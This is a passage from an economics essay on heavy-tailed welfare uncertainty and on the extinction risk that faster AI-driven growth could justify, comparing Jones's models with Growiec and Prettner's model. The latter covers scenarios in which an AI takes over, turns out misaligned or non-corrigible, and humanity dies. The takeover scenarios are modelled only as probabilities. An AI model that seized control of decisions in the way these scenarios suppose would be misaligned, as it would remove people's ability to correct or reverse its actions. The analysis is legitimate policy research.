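Strictly, Weitzman's dismal theorem is about a different infinity, the amount of consumption people would give up today for one guaranteed extra unit in the future. That amount depends on expected marginal utility, the average of c^(−γ), which diverges through the lower tail for any γ above zero. The upper tail hardly matters to the result because an extra unit is worth an enormous amount to someone close to starvation and almost nothing to someone very rich.

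The upper tail has a negligible effect on total welfare only if gamma is above 1, which puts a ceiling on the gains. Weitzman made that assumption when he put a floor under consumption. Ignoring the upper tail matters little in climate policy, where the possible gains are modest, but it is harder to justify for AI. With gamma at 0.5, the upper tail would make expected welfare infinitely good, yet the lower tail would still make a planner willing to pay any price for a guaranteed extra unit of consumption.

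### How far out the infinity lies

The divergence comes from extreme outcomes, and one can work out how extreme they have to be. Suppose the mean of Y is today's level, its estimated standard deviation is 1, gamma is 2 and k is 1. At a distance x below the mean, the loss multiplied by its probability is proportional to

e^x · (1 + x²/n)^(−(n+1)/2)

This product rises until x is 1, falls until x equals n, and then rises forever. With ten observations, it is 1 at x = 0, 0.04 at x = 10, and about 180 at x = 30. If today's American average is $40,000, x = 10 corresponds to consumption of about $1.80 per person per year. Everyone would starve long before consumption fell that low, so the infinity comes entirely from futures that could not exist.

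With three observations, however, the turning point is about $2,000 a year. Many people live on less than that today, so the part of the tail that causes the divergence starts at consumption levels people already experience. The turning point rises by a factor of 2.7 with each observation removed.

It is hard to say how many observations anyone has about AI. Weitzman loosely counted each scientific study as one observation, but he also stressed prior knowledge, represented by k. He worried less about asteroids because their orbits and past collisions are fairly well known. He also worried less about genetically modified crops because nature has already tried countless combinations of genes, and he thought artificial ones were unlikely to outcompete those that had succeeded in the wild. Transformative AI has no record of past cases, and no comparable process has already tested minds that can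 out-think people. Studies of growth help only as far as they are evidence about a world with such machines, which no one has observed.

The same calculation applies to the upper tail. If gamma is 0, so that welfare rises in proportion to money, the turning point with ten observations is 22,000 times today's consumption, or about $880 million per person per year. With gamma at 0.5, it is roughly two billion times today's consumption. Physical limits may well rule that out, but people know much less about how rich a civilisation could become than about how little food a person can survive on.

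A computer simulation would probably not reveal either infinity. Weitzman warns that models that average randomly drawn futures can miss the tail that matters most. In the example with ten observations, a future beyond the lower turning point has a probability of 8 in 10 million, so a simulation of a million futures would include fewer than one of them on average. The simulated average would be finite and seem stable. The same would be true for the upper tail if gamma were 0.

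### Starvation and extinction

The phrase "lower tail" can refer to two different disasters. If everybody survives but consumption falls towards zero, the CRRA formula with gamma above 1 gives welfare of minus infinity. If everybody dies, welfare is zero by convention, so extinction counts as infinitely better than the worst kind of poverty.

With gamma at 2 and a life-year worth six years' consumption, welfare is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's American average. At a thousandth of that average, or $40 a year, welfare is −993. If there is a 99% chance that life goes on as it is today and a 1% chance that everyone has to live on $40 a year, expected welfare is about −4. Extinction counts as zero, so a planner who applied the formula literally would prefer the certain extinction of humanity to this gamble. Nobody should accept that conclusion. People can't live on $40 a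 year, so the second outcome would also kill everyone.

Weitzman's remedy is to choose a starvation level of consumption, D, below which people die and welfare is zero. He ties D to the amount of extra consumption that would compensate a person for a small risk of death. If that amount is λ for each unit of probability, then

D = [1 + (γ − 1) · λ]^(−1/(γ − 1))

With gamma at 2 and λ at 6, D is one-seventh of today's consumption, the point where 7 − 1/c crosses zero. Weitzman uses higher values of λ because he treats the whole future as a single period. If λ is 100, his rough figure for one person's life, D is about 1%. If λ is 1,000, which he tries as a possible value for civilisation, D is about 0.1%.

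Once death is the worst possible outcome, only the good end of the distribution can produce an infinity.

| Gamma | Expected welfare without a floor | Expected welfare with death as the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Minus infinity | Finite, between 0 and ū |
| Exactly 1 | Finite if the distribution has a mean | Finite if the distribution has a mean, otherwise plus infinity |
| Below 1 | Plus infinity | Plus infinity |

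The floor also makes the exact shape of the lower tail less important. In the example with ten observations, the chance that consumption falls below one-seventh of today's level is 4.0% on the Student-t curve and 2.6% on the normal curve. It no longer matters how far below that line consumption falls, so the infinite gap between the two forecasts shrinks to 1.4 percentage points in the risk of death.

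But the answer still depends on the unknown λ, as Weitzman warned. When gamma is 2, today's welfare is λ and the ceiling on welfare is 1 + λ. Unlimited riches would therefore add 1 whatever λ is, while extinction would remove λ, so uncertainty about λ affects only the size of the loss. The greatest loss is 6 times the greatest gain if λ is 6, and 1,000 times if λ is 1,000.

### Do the usual replies also remove an infinite upside?

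Nordhaus objected that the dismal theorem holds only under limited conditions, one of which concerns how a physical change affects consumption. In Weitzman's model, the logarithm of consumption falls in proportion to warming, so a power-law tail for warming becomes a power-law tail for log consumption. Many climate models assume instead that consumption at high temperatures falls roughly as one over the square of the warming. With gamma at 2, the expected loss then depends on the average of warming squared, which is finite if the tail index is about 3, as in Weitzman's heavy-tailed curve. Raising gamma to 3 makes the loss depend on the average of warming to the fourth power, which is infinite at that tail index.

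Weitzman criticised economists for choosing the squared form out of habit. He preferred an exponential form, which gives almost the same damage at low temperatures but far more at high ones, though he admitted he couldn't prove it was better. AI's upper tail raises the same problem. Suppose the eventual capability of AI has a power-law tail. If income rises as some power of capability, income also has a power-law tail, with some index α, and expected welfare is infinite only if α is no greater than 1 − γ. If income rises exponentially with capability, expected welfare is infinite for any γ below 1. Nordhaus's objection therefore applies to the upper tail as well, but it doesn't settle the matter for either tail, because no one has data on how extreme capability affects income.

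Another response is to replace the Student-t distribution. Ñíguez and colleagues multiply a normal curve by a polynomial, which can fit data with frequent large swings. Far from the centre, the normal curve shrinks faster than any exponential grows, so expected utility is finite at every gamma. They tested this on 598 months of growth in American consumer spending, from 1961 to 2011. The data clearly didn't fit a plain normal curve, and three extreme months caused much of the mismatch. When they fitted a Student-t distribution, its estimated degrees of freedom fell to 4, the lowest value they allowed.

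That exercise shows that consumption has larger swings than a normal curve predicts, but 50 years of American spending can't show the odds of a collapse or a thousandfold gain. The new curve gives finite answers because it was chosen to have thin outer tails. Cutting off the distribution at some worst and best case would work equally well, and so would ruling out very large values of s in advance. Weitzman's warning about floors applies to all these methods, because the answer then depends on where the modeller sets the cutoff. For AI, the modeller has to choose a cutoff at each end. An optimist can set the lower one close to today's income and the upper one far away, and a pessimist can do the reverse.

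Bounding the utility function treats the two tails more evenly. If welfare has both a floor and a ceiling, expected welfare is finite for any probability distribution. CRRA utility with gamma above 1 already has a ceiling, so the modeler only has to add a floor at death. With gamma at 1 or below, the modeler also has to add a ceiling and explain why life could not keep getting better.

One can also accept that marginal utility is infinite but deny that this calls for infinite sacrifice. Even if the first guaranteed unit of consumption is infinitely valuable, the second need not be. If society could guarantee everyone 1% of today's consumption in every possible future, then with gamma at 2 no extra unit would ever be worth more than 10,000 times what it is worth now, so a modest sacrifice would end the divergence. This reply works for poverty but not for extinction, because no stock of goods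 can guarantee consumption to people who are dead. It also doesn't remove an infinite upside, because a guaranteed minimum doesn't change the upper tail.

Discounting the future doesn't make an infinite expected loss finite. A planner who cares about people in 200 years only a millionth as much as about people today would multiply the loss by a millionth, and it would still be infinite. Weitzman concluded that arguments about the discount rate, which had dominated the economics of climate change, might matter less than arguments about catastrophe. Likewise, discounting would not make an infinite expected gain finite for a planner with gamma below 1.

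### Booms and disasters in one model

Models of share prices include both extremes in a more manageable way. *Rare Booms and Disasters in a Multisector Endowment Economy* (Tsai and Wachter, 2014) allows for both sudden leaps and collapses in the same economy. A much simpler model with invented numbers shows how this approach can give finite answers.

Suppose that each year brings a 2% chance of a disaster that halves consumption and a 2% chance of a boom that doubles it, with no other growth. Over T years, the average of c^(1−γ) is

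exp( T · [0.02 · (2^(γ−1) − 1) + 0.02 · (2^(1−γ) − 1)] )

The first term inside the square brackets comes from disasters and the second from booms. After 50 years, consumption is as likely to have doubled as halved, and as likely to have risen eightfold as fallen to an eighth. Expected welfare, which starts at 6 in every case, depends on gamma as follows.

| Gamma | Expected welfare after 50 years |
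|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.26 |
| 1 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 5.35 |

Gamma still determines whether the uncertainty is good or bad on balance, but the effects are now modest. Welfare is finite because the number of booms or disasters in 50 years has a thin tail. Thirty disasters would reduce consumption to about a billionth of its starting level, but the chance of that many disasters is far too small to matter.

The thin tail relies on knowing the yearly probabilities. If a forecaster has to estimate the chance of a disaster, p, from a record of R years, a high value of p becomes less credible only in proportion to e^(−Rp), apart from factors that change more slowly. The expected loss grows with p as e^(pT(2^(γ−1) − 1)). With gamma above 1, it is therefore finite only if

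R > T · (2^(γ−1) − 1)

For a 50-year forecast, the record must be longer than 50 years if gamma is 2 and longer than 150 years if gamma is 3. With gamma below 1, booms are the problem instead, and the record must be longer than about 21 years if gamma is 0.5. The economic record can be long enough for wars and depressions, but there is no record for transformative AI, so any finite estimate in this model has to come from prior beliefs about the probabilities or from limits on welfare itself.

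## How much extinction risk could faster growth justify?

If death is the worst outcome and welfare has a ceiling, expected welfare is finite however heavy the tails are, and a planner can calculate the largest risk worth taking. Two groups of economists have calculated this cutoff for AI. Both used a gamma of 2, but one group got several per cent and the other about one in 100,000.

### From welfare to a cutoff

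Going ahead has the higher expected welfare when (1 − δ) · W₁ > W₀. Because the good outcome is itself uncertain, W₁ has to be an average over everything that might happen if humanity survives, written E[W₁]. Rearranging the inequality gives the rule to deploy AI if

δ < 1 − W₀ / E[W₁]

The right-hand side is the extinction cutoff, the highest risk the planner would tolerate. The planner is indifferent at that risk, so a society that always accepted it would gain nothing on average.

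Suppose that incomes would stay at today's level forever without AI, but would jump immediately and permanently to a new level with it. We can then compare welfare in a single year, because discounting and population size scale welfare equally in both cases. Today's consumption is 1 and today's welfare is v, in units where a 1% rise in consumption adds about 0.01 to welfare. If G is the expected gain in welfare for survivors, the cutoff for acceptable extinction risk is G/(v + G).

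For small gains, gamma hardly matters, and the cutoff is roughly the percentage gain in income divided by v. Acemoglu estimates a 0.7% rise in productivity over ten years. If we generously treat that as an immediate and permanent rise in everyone's income, it would justify an extinction risk of about 0.12% when v is 6.

For large gains, gamma matters a great deal. When it is above 1, welfare can rise by at most 1/(γ − 1) from today's level, however rich people become. Putting that in place of G gives

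cutoff ≤ 1 / (1 + (γ − 1) · v)

When v is 6, the limit on extinction risk is 25% if gamma is 1.5, 14.3% if gamma is 2 and 7.7% if gamma is 3. These limits apply to an AI that would make every survivor infinitely rich on the day of its release, so a more optimistic growth forecast cannot raise them.

The limit also depends on who is choosing. Jones points out that people with low consumption have more to gain and should be more willing to gamble. With gamma at 2, someone who consumes half the American average has welfare of 5 and the same ceiling of 7, so their limit is 29%, compared with 7% for someone who consumes twice the average. A global planner would therefore accept more risk than an American one, though the formula is least reliable at low incomes.

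### A heavy upper tail, worked through

The following example uses invented numbers, and its arithmetic and cutoffs don't come from any published paper. Suppose that if humanity survives, AI multiplies everyone's income by a factor of at least 1, and the chance that this factor exceeds x is x^(−α). The chance of a more than tenfold gain is then 1% if α is 2, 10% if α is 1, and 32% if α is 0.5.

To find the expected gain, think of income as rising in small steps. The step at level x adds welfare in proportion to x^(−γ), and it happens in a share x^(−α) of cases. Adding up all the steps gives

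G = ∫ x^(−γ) · x^(−α) dx = 1 / (α + γ − 1)

where the integral runs from 1 to infinity. It is finite only if alpha and gamma add up to more than 1. The cutoff is then

1 / (1 + (α + γ − 1) · v)

With v at 6, the results are as follows.

| Tail index | Gamma = 2 | Gamma = 1 | Gamma = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.3% | 7.7% | 10% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 14.3% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 25% | 100% |

Alpha and gamma enter the formula only through their sum, so lowering alpha, the tail index, by 1 raises the cutoff as much as lowering gamma by 1. As alpha falls towards zero, the cutoff approaches an upper limit of 14.3% if gamma is 2 and 100% if gamma is 1. If gamma is 0.5, the cutoff reaches 100% when alpha falls to 0.5, because expected welfare is then infinite and any chance of survival is enough to justify the risk.

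Suppose physical limits stop incomes from rising more than a thousandfold. For the heaviest tail in the table, this cap lowers the cutoff from 100% to 54% at a gamma of 0.5, while a millionfold cap would lower it to 70%. At a gamma of 1, the thousandfold cap lowers the cutoff only from 25% to 24.4%, and at a gamma of 2 the change is too small to show at one decimal place. A planner with a gamma of 2 can therefore ignore how far growth could eventually go, but a planner with a gamma of 0.5 can't decide without knowing this, which the evidence can't settle.

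### Running AI for a limited time

In the simpler of his two models, Jones lets society choose how long to use AI instead of making it choose between all and nothing. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, published the analysis in a journal; the figures here come from the 2023 working paper. While AI runs, consumption grows at a rate g, and there is a yearly probability δ that everyone dies. After T years society switches it off and growth stops. To keep the mathematics simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at the start, so expected welfare is proportional to

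e^(−δT) · u(e^(gT))

One more year of AI raises consumption by a fraction g, which is worth g · u′(c) · c. It also brings a probability δ of losing u(c). The planner should keep going until the two are equal, which happens when

v(c) = g / δ

The left-hand side is the value of a life-year, which rises as people grow richer. Each year of AI-driven growth therefore makes the risk less worth taking, because survivors have more to lose and less to gain from further growth.

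Jones assumes that AI raises growth to 10% a year, which is deliberately high to give AI the benefit of the doubt, and that it carries a 1% annual risk of extinction, a figure he calls "completely made up". The planner should then keep running AI until a life-year is worth ten years' consumption, up from six today. With log utility, this takes 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and the total risk of extinction reaches 1 in 3. With gamma at 2, the value of a life-year rises much faster, so the planner stops after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of about 4%. With gamma at 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, with a total risk of 2%.

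The planner chooses to run a 1-in-3 risk but would tolerate a higher one for the same reward. A planner with log utility would accept a risk of up to 40% for a 55-fold rise in consumption offered as a single package, because welfare would go from 6 to 10. The planner stops earlier because the last few years of growth would add too little to justify the added risk.

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio g/δ is 5. A life-year is already worth more than that, so the planner never turns AI on, whatever gamma is. Log utility therefore justifies less risk than the 1-in-3 result suggests, but it makes the decision extremely sensitive to the yearly risk, which nobody knows. The table applies Jones's formula to other yearly risks.

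| Yearly risk | Log utility: years of use | Log utility: total risk | Gamma = 2: years of use | Gamma = 2: total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5% | 7 | 10% | 0.9 | 1.4% |
| 1% | 40 | 33% | 4.5 | 4.4% |
| 0.5% | 140 | 50% | 11 | 5.3% |
| 0.1% | 940 | 61% | 27 | 2.6% |

Under log utility, making AI safer raises the total risk of extinction, because the planner then uses it for so much longer. As the yearly risk approaches zero, the total approaches 63%. With gamma at 2, the total risk peaks at a little over 5% and then falls. Making AI safer eventually lowers the total risk only if the planner loses interest in further growth.

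The model has no growth once AI is off, which favors using AI. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, an online commentary for effective altruists, adds ordinary growth of 2% a year outside the period of AI use. In the case where this matters most, the best period of use falls from 37 years to 15, and in another the planner no longer uses AI at all. Ordinary growth reduces AI's growth advantage from ten percentage points a year to eight. It also makes extinction a greater loss, because incomes would otherwise have kept rising.

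A society might also face several separate gambles. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the pseudonymous blogger harsimony (2024) warns that applying a cutoff that tolerates very high risks at one turning point after another ensures ruin. Whether the cutoffs here would lead to ruin in this way depends on gamma.

Suppose a planner faces a series of technologies, each of which doubles income and carries the highest risk the planner would accept. The chance of surviving each step is welfare before it divided by welfare after it. Multiplying these fractions cancels the intermediate levels, so the chance of surviving the whole series is starting welfare divided by final welfare. With log utility, the total risk is 54% after ten doublings and 70% after twenty, and it approaches 100% as the doublings continue. With gamma at 2, the planner would accept a 7.7% risk for the first doubling, 3.7%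 for the second and 1.8% for the third, and the total never exceeds 14.3% however many doublings follow.

### Deploying AI for good

Jones's richer model spreads growth over time. Society makes a permanent choice either never to deploy AI or to deploy it and face a single, immediate risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year. With AI, it either grows at 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately in a singularity. The planner discounts future welfare at an effective rate of 2% a year, of which 1% is impatience minus the birth rate and 1% is the ordinary death rate.

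The calculation for gamma of 2 is short. A person's welfare each year is 7 − 1/c, and the planner adds it up over all future years with the discount rate r. If consumption grows at a rate g from a starting level of 1, the total is

7/r − 1/(r + g)

When r is 0.02, ordinary growth of 2% gives 350 − 25 = 325, growth of 10% gives 350 − 8.3 = 341.7, and a singularity gives the full 350. The cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9% for 10% growth and 1 − 325/350 = 7.1% for a singularity. Jones reports the following cutoffs for AI that doesn't affect how long people live.

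| Gamma | Growth of 10% a year | Immediate singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

Infinite consumption raises the cutoff by only about two percentage points when gamma is 2, and by less than one when gamma is 3. When gamma is 1.01, welfare still has a ceiling, but the ceiling is 106, compared with 6 today, so a singularity justifies almost any risk. When gamma is 1 or below, the cutoff for a singularity is 100%. Jones finds this result unappealing and sees it as consistent with economists' usual focus on values above 1. He also gets much higher cutoffs when AI lengthens lives.

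The singularity column is lower than the limits of 14.3% and 7.7% because people would have become richer anyway. In Jones's formula, ordinary growth at a rate g₀ divides the limit by

1 + (γ − 1) · g₀ / r

With growth and discounting both at 2%, this cuts the limit to a half when gamma is 2 and to a third when gamma is 3. If welfare has a ceiling, the main benefit of a singularity is speed, because it brings people close to the ceiling now, while ordinary growth would get their descendants there in a century or two. A planner who discounts the future less should value that speed less, because the years in which AI makes people noticeably better off count for a smaller share of total welfare.

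### Tolerated risk after an AI takeover

Growiec and Prettner use a similar model but ask specifically about an AI takeover, after which machines make the world's main decisions and humans can't reverse them. In the version of April 2026, consumption grows at 1.75% a year without a takeover. With one, the AI's goals may turn out to be misaligned, meaning incompatible with human flourishing, in which case everyone dies immediately. If they are compatible, fast growth continues forever. With growth of 30% a year after a successful takeover and a discount rate of 3%, the highest tolerable risk of misalignment is

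- 45% if gamma is 1
- 0.28% if gamma is 1.5
- about 0.001% if gamma is 2.

Growiec and Prettner treat 1.5 as the realistic value. For that case, they write that the planner would accept a risk of "about 0.0028%", which is a hundred times too low. Their table gives a probability of 0.0028, or 0.28%, and a later summary in the same paper gives the correct percentage.

The growth rate matters much more when welfare can rise without limit. Increasing growth from 5% to 40% raises the tolerable risk from 9% to 53% when gamma is 1, but only from 0.0005% to 0.0012% when gamma is 2. Growiec and Prettner also try a gamma of 0.7, where expected welfare is infinite in many cases and some comparisons have no answer.

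They state that a more patient population would accept a higher risk of immediate extinction, but their figures support this only when gamma is 1 or below. At gamma of 1, the tolerable risk at 30% growth is 88% with a discount rate of 0.2% and 34% with a rate of 5%. At gamma of 2 the order reverses, with 0.0002% at the lower rate and 0.0013% at the higher one. The ceiling again explains the difference. A patient planner would otherwise expect faster growth to bring centuries of widening advantage, but under a ceiling that advantage fades as ordinary growth catches up.

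Growiec and Prettner also ask how long extinction would have to be delayed if it were certain to follow a takeover. With the same growth and discounting, the planner would accept a takeover if extinction came at least 42 years later at gamma of 1, 196 years later at gamma of 1.5 and 379 years later at gamma of 2. The planner accepts a distant extinction mostly because discounting gives little weight to people who live in later centuries. At 3% a year, with welfare near its ceiling throughout, everything that happens after 196 years has a weight of e^(−0.03 · 196), or 0.28%, which equals the tolerable risk of immediate extinction at gamma of 1.5. At gamma of 2, everything after 379 years has a weight of 0.001%, which also equals the tolerable risk.

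The same reasoning applies to an AI that starts out well aligned but can't correct its goals when circumstances change, which Growiec and Prettner call non-corrigible. If that leads to extinction after 50 years, the planner with a gamma of 1.5 would accept a probability of about 1.2%, four times the figure for immediate extinction, because discounting reduces the loss to 22% of its full size. But if the yearly danger grows with the logarithm of consumption, so that steady growth raises it every year, they conclude that the planner should never accept a takeover.

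### The same curve from two starting points

The two papers give fairly similar answers for log utility, but at a gamma of 2, Jones would accept a risk thousands of times as high as Growiec and Prettner would. Different growth and discount rates can't explain this gap. With Growiec and Prettner's 30% growth, 1.75% ordinary growth and 3% discounting, but a life-year still worth six years' consumption, the cutoff at a gamma of 2 would be 7.8%.

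The explanation lies in where each paper puts the line between a life worth living and death. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of a subsistence level, C, and write welfare as

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ)

This function is zero at subsistence, where C is 1, so it matches the convention that death counts as zero. When gamma is 2, it becomes 1 − 1/C. Jones's 7 − 1/c is the same curve in different units, with subsistence at a seventh of today's consumption. The planners differ only in how far above subsistence they think people now live.

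Growiec and Prettner describe starting consumption as today's level, without stating a number, but their table of tolerated risks implies one. Writing C₀ for it, the tolerable risk at gamma of 2 is very close to

(0.03 / C₀) · [1/(0.03 + 0.0175) − 1/(0.03 + 0.30)] = 0.54 / C₀

Setting this equal to the table's 0.0000115 makes C₀ about 47,000. The same value reproduces the table's 45% at gamma of 1 and 0.28% at gamma of 1.5, so it is almost certainly the one used. It implies that people today consume 47,000 times what they need to survive, which would put subsistence at less than a dollar a year for an American on $40,000 a year. The average American consumes roughly $47,000 a year, so the calculation may have used dollars, with subsistence set at one dollar a year. That is a guess, but the effect on the results doesn't depend on it.

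When gamma is 2, the value of a life-year in this formula is C₀ − 1, or about 47,000 years' consumption, compared with 6 for Jones. The next table shows how the choice affects the tolerable risk, using Growiec and Prettner's growth rates and discounting throughout. Only the first row comes from their paper. In the last row, subsistence is a fiftieth of today's consumption, or $800 a year for the average American.

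| Assumption | Gamma = 1 | Gamma = 1.5 | Gamma = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption of 47,000 times subsistence | 45% | 0.28% | 0.001% |
| Life-year worth 6 years' consumption | 59% | 16% | 7.8% |
| Consumption of 50 times subsistence | 68% | 8.8% | 1.1% |

With consumption at 47,000 times subsistence, a life-year is worth 11 years' consumption at a gamma of 1, about 430 at 1.5 and 47,000 at 2. Raising gamma while keeping the subsistence level fixed therefore reduces the gains from further growth and also makes life far more valuable relative to consumption. Jones avoids the second effect by resetting the utility curve for each gamma so that a life-year is always worth six years' consumption. Most of the fall in Growiec and Prettner's tolerable risk, from 45% to a thousandth of a per cent, comes from the rising value of life.

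We can check these values against how people trade money for risks to their own lives. At gamma of 2 and $40,000 of consumption a year, a life-year is worth 47,000 times as much, or $1.9 billion, and 40 years of life are worth $75 billion. A person with these preferences would demand $75,000 to take a one-in-a-million risk of death, while the standard American estimate of $10 million for a statistical life implies about $10. At gamma of 1.5 the figure is about $690, still far too high, and at gamma of 1 it is $17, close to the evidence. The results for 1.5 and 2 are therefore hard to defend as descriptions of how people make these trades. Growiec and Prettner posted replication files in May 2026 that should make it easy to rerun the tables with another starting value.

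There may still be good reasons to value humanity's survival more than people's everyday choices imply. Jones notes that his planner sees no difference between a tenth of the population dying and a 10% chance of everyone dying, since each person faces the same risk in both cases. Many people think the second is worse, and he accepts that this could justify lower cutoffs. Growiec and Prettner cite an evolutionary argument by Robson and Samuelson that people should be more averse to risks that everyone shares than to equal risks that strike individuals separately. If a life-year were worth 1,000 years' consumption when all of humanity is at stake, even infinite wealth would justify a risk of only 0.1% at gamma of 2. A planner could choose such a value openly and defend it, rather than let it follow, unstated, from a choice of units.

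### Which probability to compare with the cutoff

Published estimates of "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes human extinction or something as bad, run from below 0.01% to above 95% in Growiec and Prettner's list. Most such estimates are not directly comparable with these cutoffs, because they allow for the chance that transformative AI never arrives, while the cutoffs apply to a society that is about to deploy it.

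Their own breakdown makes the gap visible. They split p(doom) into four probabilities: that transformative AI arrives (p₁), that it takes over (p₂), that it is misaligned from the start (p₃), and that an initially aligned AI is non-corrigible (p₄). The total is

p₁ · p₂ · [p₃ + (1 − p₃) · p₄]

In their model, explosive growth comes only with a takeover, so the risk to weigh against that growth is the part in square brackets. They chose the probabilities below to illustrate different people's overall estimates, and warn readers not to attribute these numbers to those people.

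| Scenario | p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄ | p(doom) | Risk if AI takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four equally uncertain | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 19% | 75% |
| Matched to Elon Musk's estimate | 1, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 15% | 19% |
| Matched to superforecasters' estimate | 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.38% | 19% |
| Matched to Yann LeCun's estimate | 0.5, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01% | 2% |

Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, estimate the risk at 0.38%, well below Jones's cutoff of 4.9% for 10% growth at gamma of 2. In this illustration, their estimate is low mainly because a takeover is unlikely. Once a takeover is about to happen, the risk is 19%, which is well above the cutoff and the same as in the scenario matched to Musk's much higher estimate. Even the most optimistic row, at 2%, slightly exceeds the 1.9% cutoff for 10% growth at gamma of 3.

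Some of the risk in the last column would come later, so a planner who discounts the future would count it as somewhat smaller. The comparison would also change if AI could bring very fast growth while people kept control, because society could then have much of the upper tail without accepting the risk of a takeover. Growiec and Prettner doubt this is possible because they expect slow human decisions to hold the economy back.

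## Is the welfare gained from consumption really bounded?

For an immediate singularity, Jones's planner would accept a 93% risk of extinction if gamma is 1.01 but only 2.6% if gamma is 3. The best evidence for choosing between such values would come from people who were already hundreds of times richer than today's average and had to decide how much danger to accept to become richer still, but nobody has that evidence. Economists instead estimate gamma from people on ordinary incomes and assume that it stays the same as incomes grow. But the estimates disagree, and a curve that fits ordinary incomes could take almost any shape at higher ones.

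### One number with three jobs

In the CRRA formula, gamma describes both how much people dislike risk to their consumption and how much they dislike consumption that is uneven over time. Together with the constant ū, it also determines how much more they would pay for safety as they grow richer. These are different attitudes, and one number may not fit all three.

Saving behaviour suggests a high gamma. When interest rises, people can gain by spending less now and more later, but those who strongly dislike uneven consumption will hardly respond. In the standard model, a one-point rise in the interest rate raises consumption growth by 1/gamma points. Robert Hall, in *Intertemporal Substitution in Consumption* (1988), found that the response in American data was unlikely to be much above 0.1 and might be zero, which would put gamma at 10 or more. Tomáš Havránek reviewed 169 studies of this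 response in 2015 and concluded that researchers too often left out small or negative results. After correcting for this, he estimated a response of about 0.3 to 0.4 for people who own financial assets, so gamma would be between 2.5 and 3.3.

Evidence from working hours points the other way. If the value of extra money fell quickly as people got richer, they would work much less when their wages rose. Raj Chetty's *A New Method of Estimating Risk Aversion* (2006) applied this idea to 33 studies of labour supply. The average gamma was 0.71 and the range was 0.15 to 1.78, assuming that how much people work doesn't affect how much they value consumption. A gamma above 2 would require larger cuts in hours than any of the studies found.

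Estimates of gamma based on risk-taking in financial markets are even higher. In the simplest models, gamma has to be well above 10 to explain why shares have earned so much more than safe bonds. Most economists take this as a sign that the models leave something out.

Growiec and Prettner use values from 0.7 to 2 and prefer those above 1, citing Hall and Chetty among others. But Hall's result, taken at face value, is far outside that range, and Chetty's average is below 1. Growiec and Prettner also warn that nobody knows how a person's wish to smooth consumption relates to humanity's willingness to risk extinction, which they call "uncharted territory". The most relevant evidence for a choice between wealth and survival is probably how people trade money against risks to their own lives.

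### A test from the value of life

The CRRA formula predicts how fast the value of a statistical life should rise with income. The derivation takes three lines.

1. A year of life is worth V = u(c)/u′(c) in units of consumption, so log V = log u(c) − log u′(c).
2. When consumption rises by 1%, u rises by (u′(c) · c/u(c))%, which is 1/v %, and u′ falls by gamma %.
3. V therefore rises by (gamma + 1/v)%.

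The value of a statistical life is V multiplied by the years a person has left, so if those years don't change, both values rise by the same percentage when income rises by 1%. That percentage is the income elasticity. With v at 6, it should be 1.17 under log utility and 2.17 if gamma is 2. A measured elasticity above 1.17 would therefore favour a ceiling on welfare, and one below it would favour no ceiling.

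This also shows how poorly one number can serve all three purposes. If gamma were 10, as Hall's result implies, a 10% rise in income would multiply the value of a life by 2.6, far more than any study has found.

Viscusi and Masterman (2017), in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, collected 953 estimates from 68 studies of the extra pay that workers receive for dangerous jobs. Masterman and Viscusi (2018), in *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, used surveys that ask people what they would pay for safety. Costa and Kahn (2003), in *Changes in the Value of Life, 1940-1980*, followed the United States as it grew richer. They used data from each ten-yearly census to estimate how much more men earned in industries with higher death rates. Their estimate of the value of a life rose from about $1 million in 1940 to between $4 million and $5 million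 in 1980, in 1990 dollars. The last column below shows the gamma implied by each elasticity, which is the elasticity minus 1/6.

| Evidence | Income elasticity | Implied gamma |
|---|---|---|
| American workers (Viscusi and Masterman) | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Workers in other countries (Viscusi and Masterman) | About 1.1 | About 0.9 |
| Surveys, richer countries (Masterman and Viscusi) | About 0.55 | About 0.4 |
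| Surveys, poorer countries (Masterman and Viscusi) | About 1.0 | About 0.8 |
| United States over time (Costa and Kahn) | 1.5 to 1.7 | 1.3 to 1.5 |

Four of the five rows imply that welfare has no ceiling and that a planner should therefore tolerate a great deal of risk for a large enough gain. The exception is the row that tracks a whole society becoming richer, which is the kind of change AI might bring about. None of the rows supports a gamma of 2, though Costa and Kahn get an elasticity slightly above 2 when they control for the fall in average workplace danger.

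### How much the test can bear

The low figures don't prove that welfare is unlimited, because the formula concerns consumption, while the studies measure income. If people who earn 10% more consume only 7% more, an elasticity of 0.7 with respect to income becomes 1.0 with respect to consumption. One year's pay may also be a poor measure of the lifetime income a worker expects, which would lower the measured elasticity further.

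Viscusi and Masterman also compare estimates only within each study, so their main results come from differences between groups of workers, such as those in different occupations, rather than from whole countries growing richer. They had good reason to be wary of comparing countries directly, because the average value of a life was higher in the foreign studies ($15.6 million) than in the American ones ($13.0 million), although the foreign workers earned about a third less. They think foreign researchers used American figures to judge which results were plausible enough to publish. Correcting for selective publication lowered the American elasticity from 0.72 to 0.52 but barely changed the foreign one.

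The estimates over time have problems too. Costa and Kahn had only five dates, and one of their two methods gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.9 to 2.1, which includes 1.17, the value for log utility. Americans also became healthier in old age over those decades, and in Costa and Kahn's model people demand more pay for risking death when young if they expect a better retirement. So rising income may not explain all of the increase. But they list enough biases in the opposite direction to regard their trend as a lower bound. They also cite a study of Taiwan between 1982 and 1997 that found an elasticity of 1.5 to 2.5.

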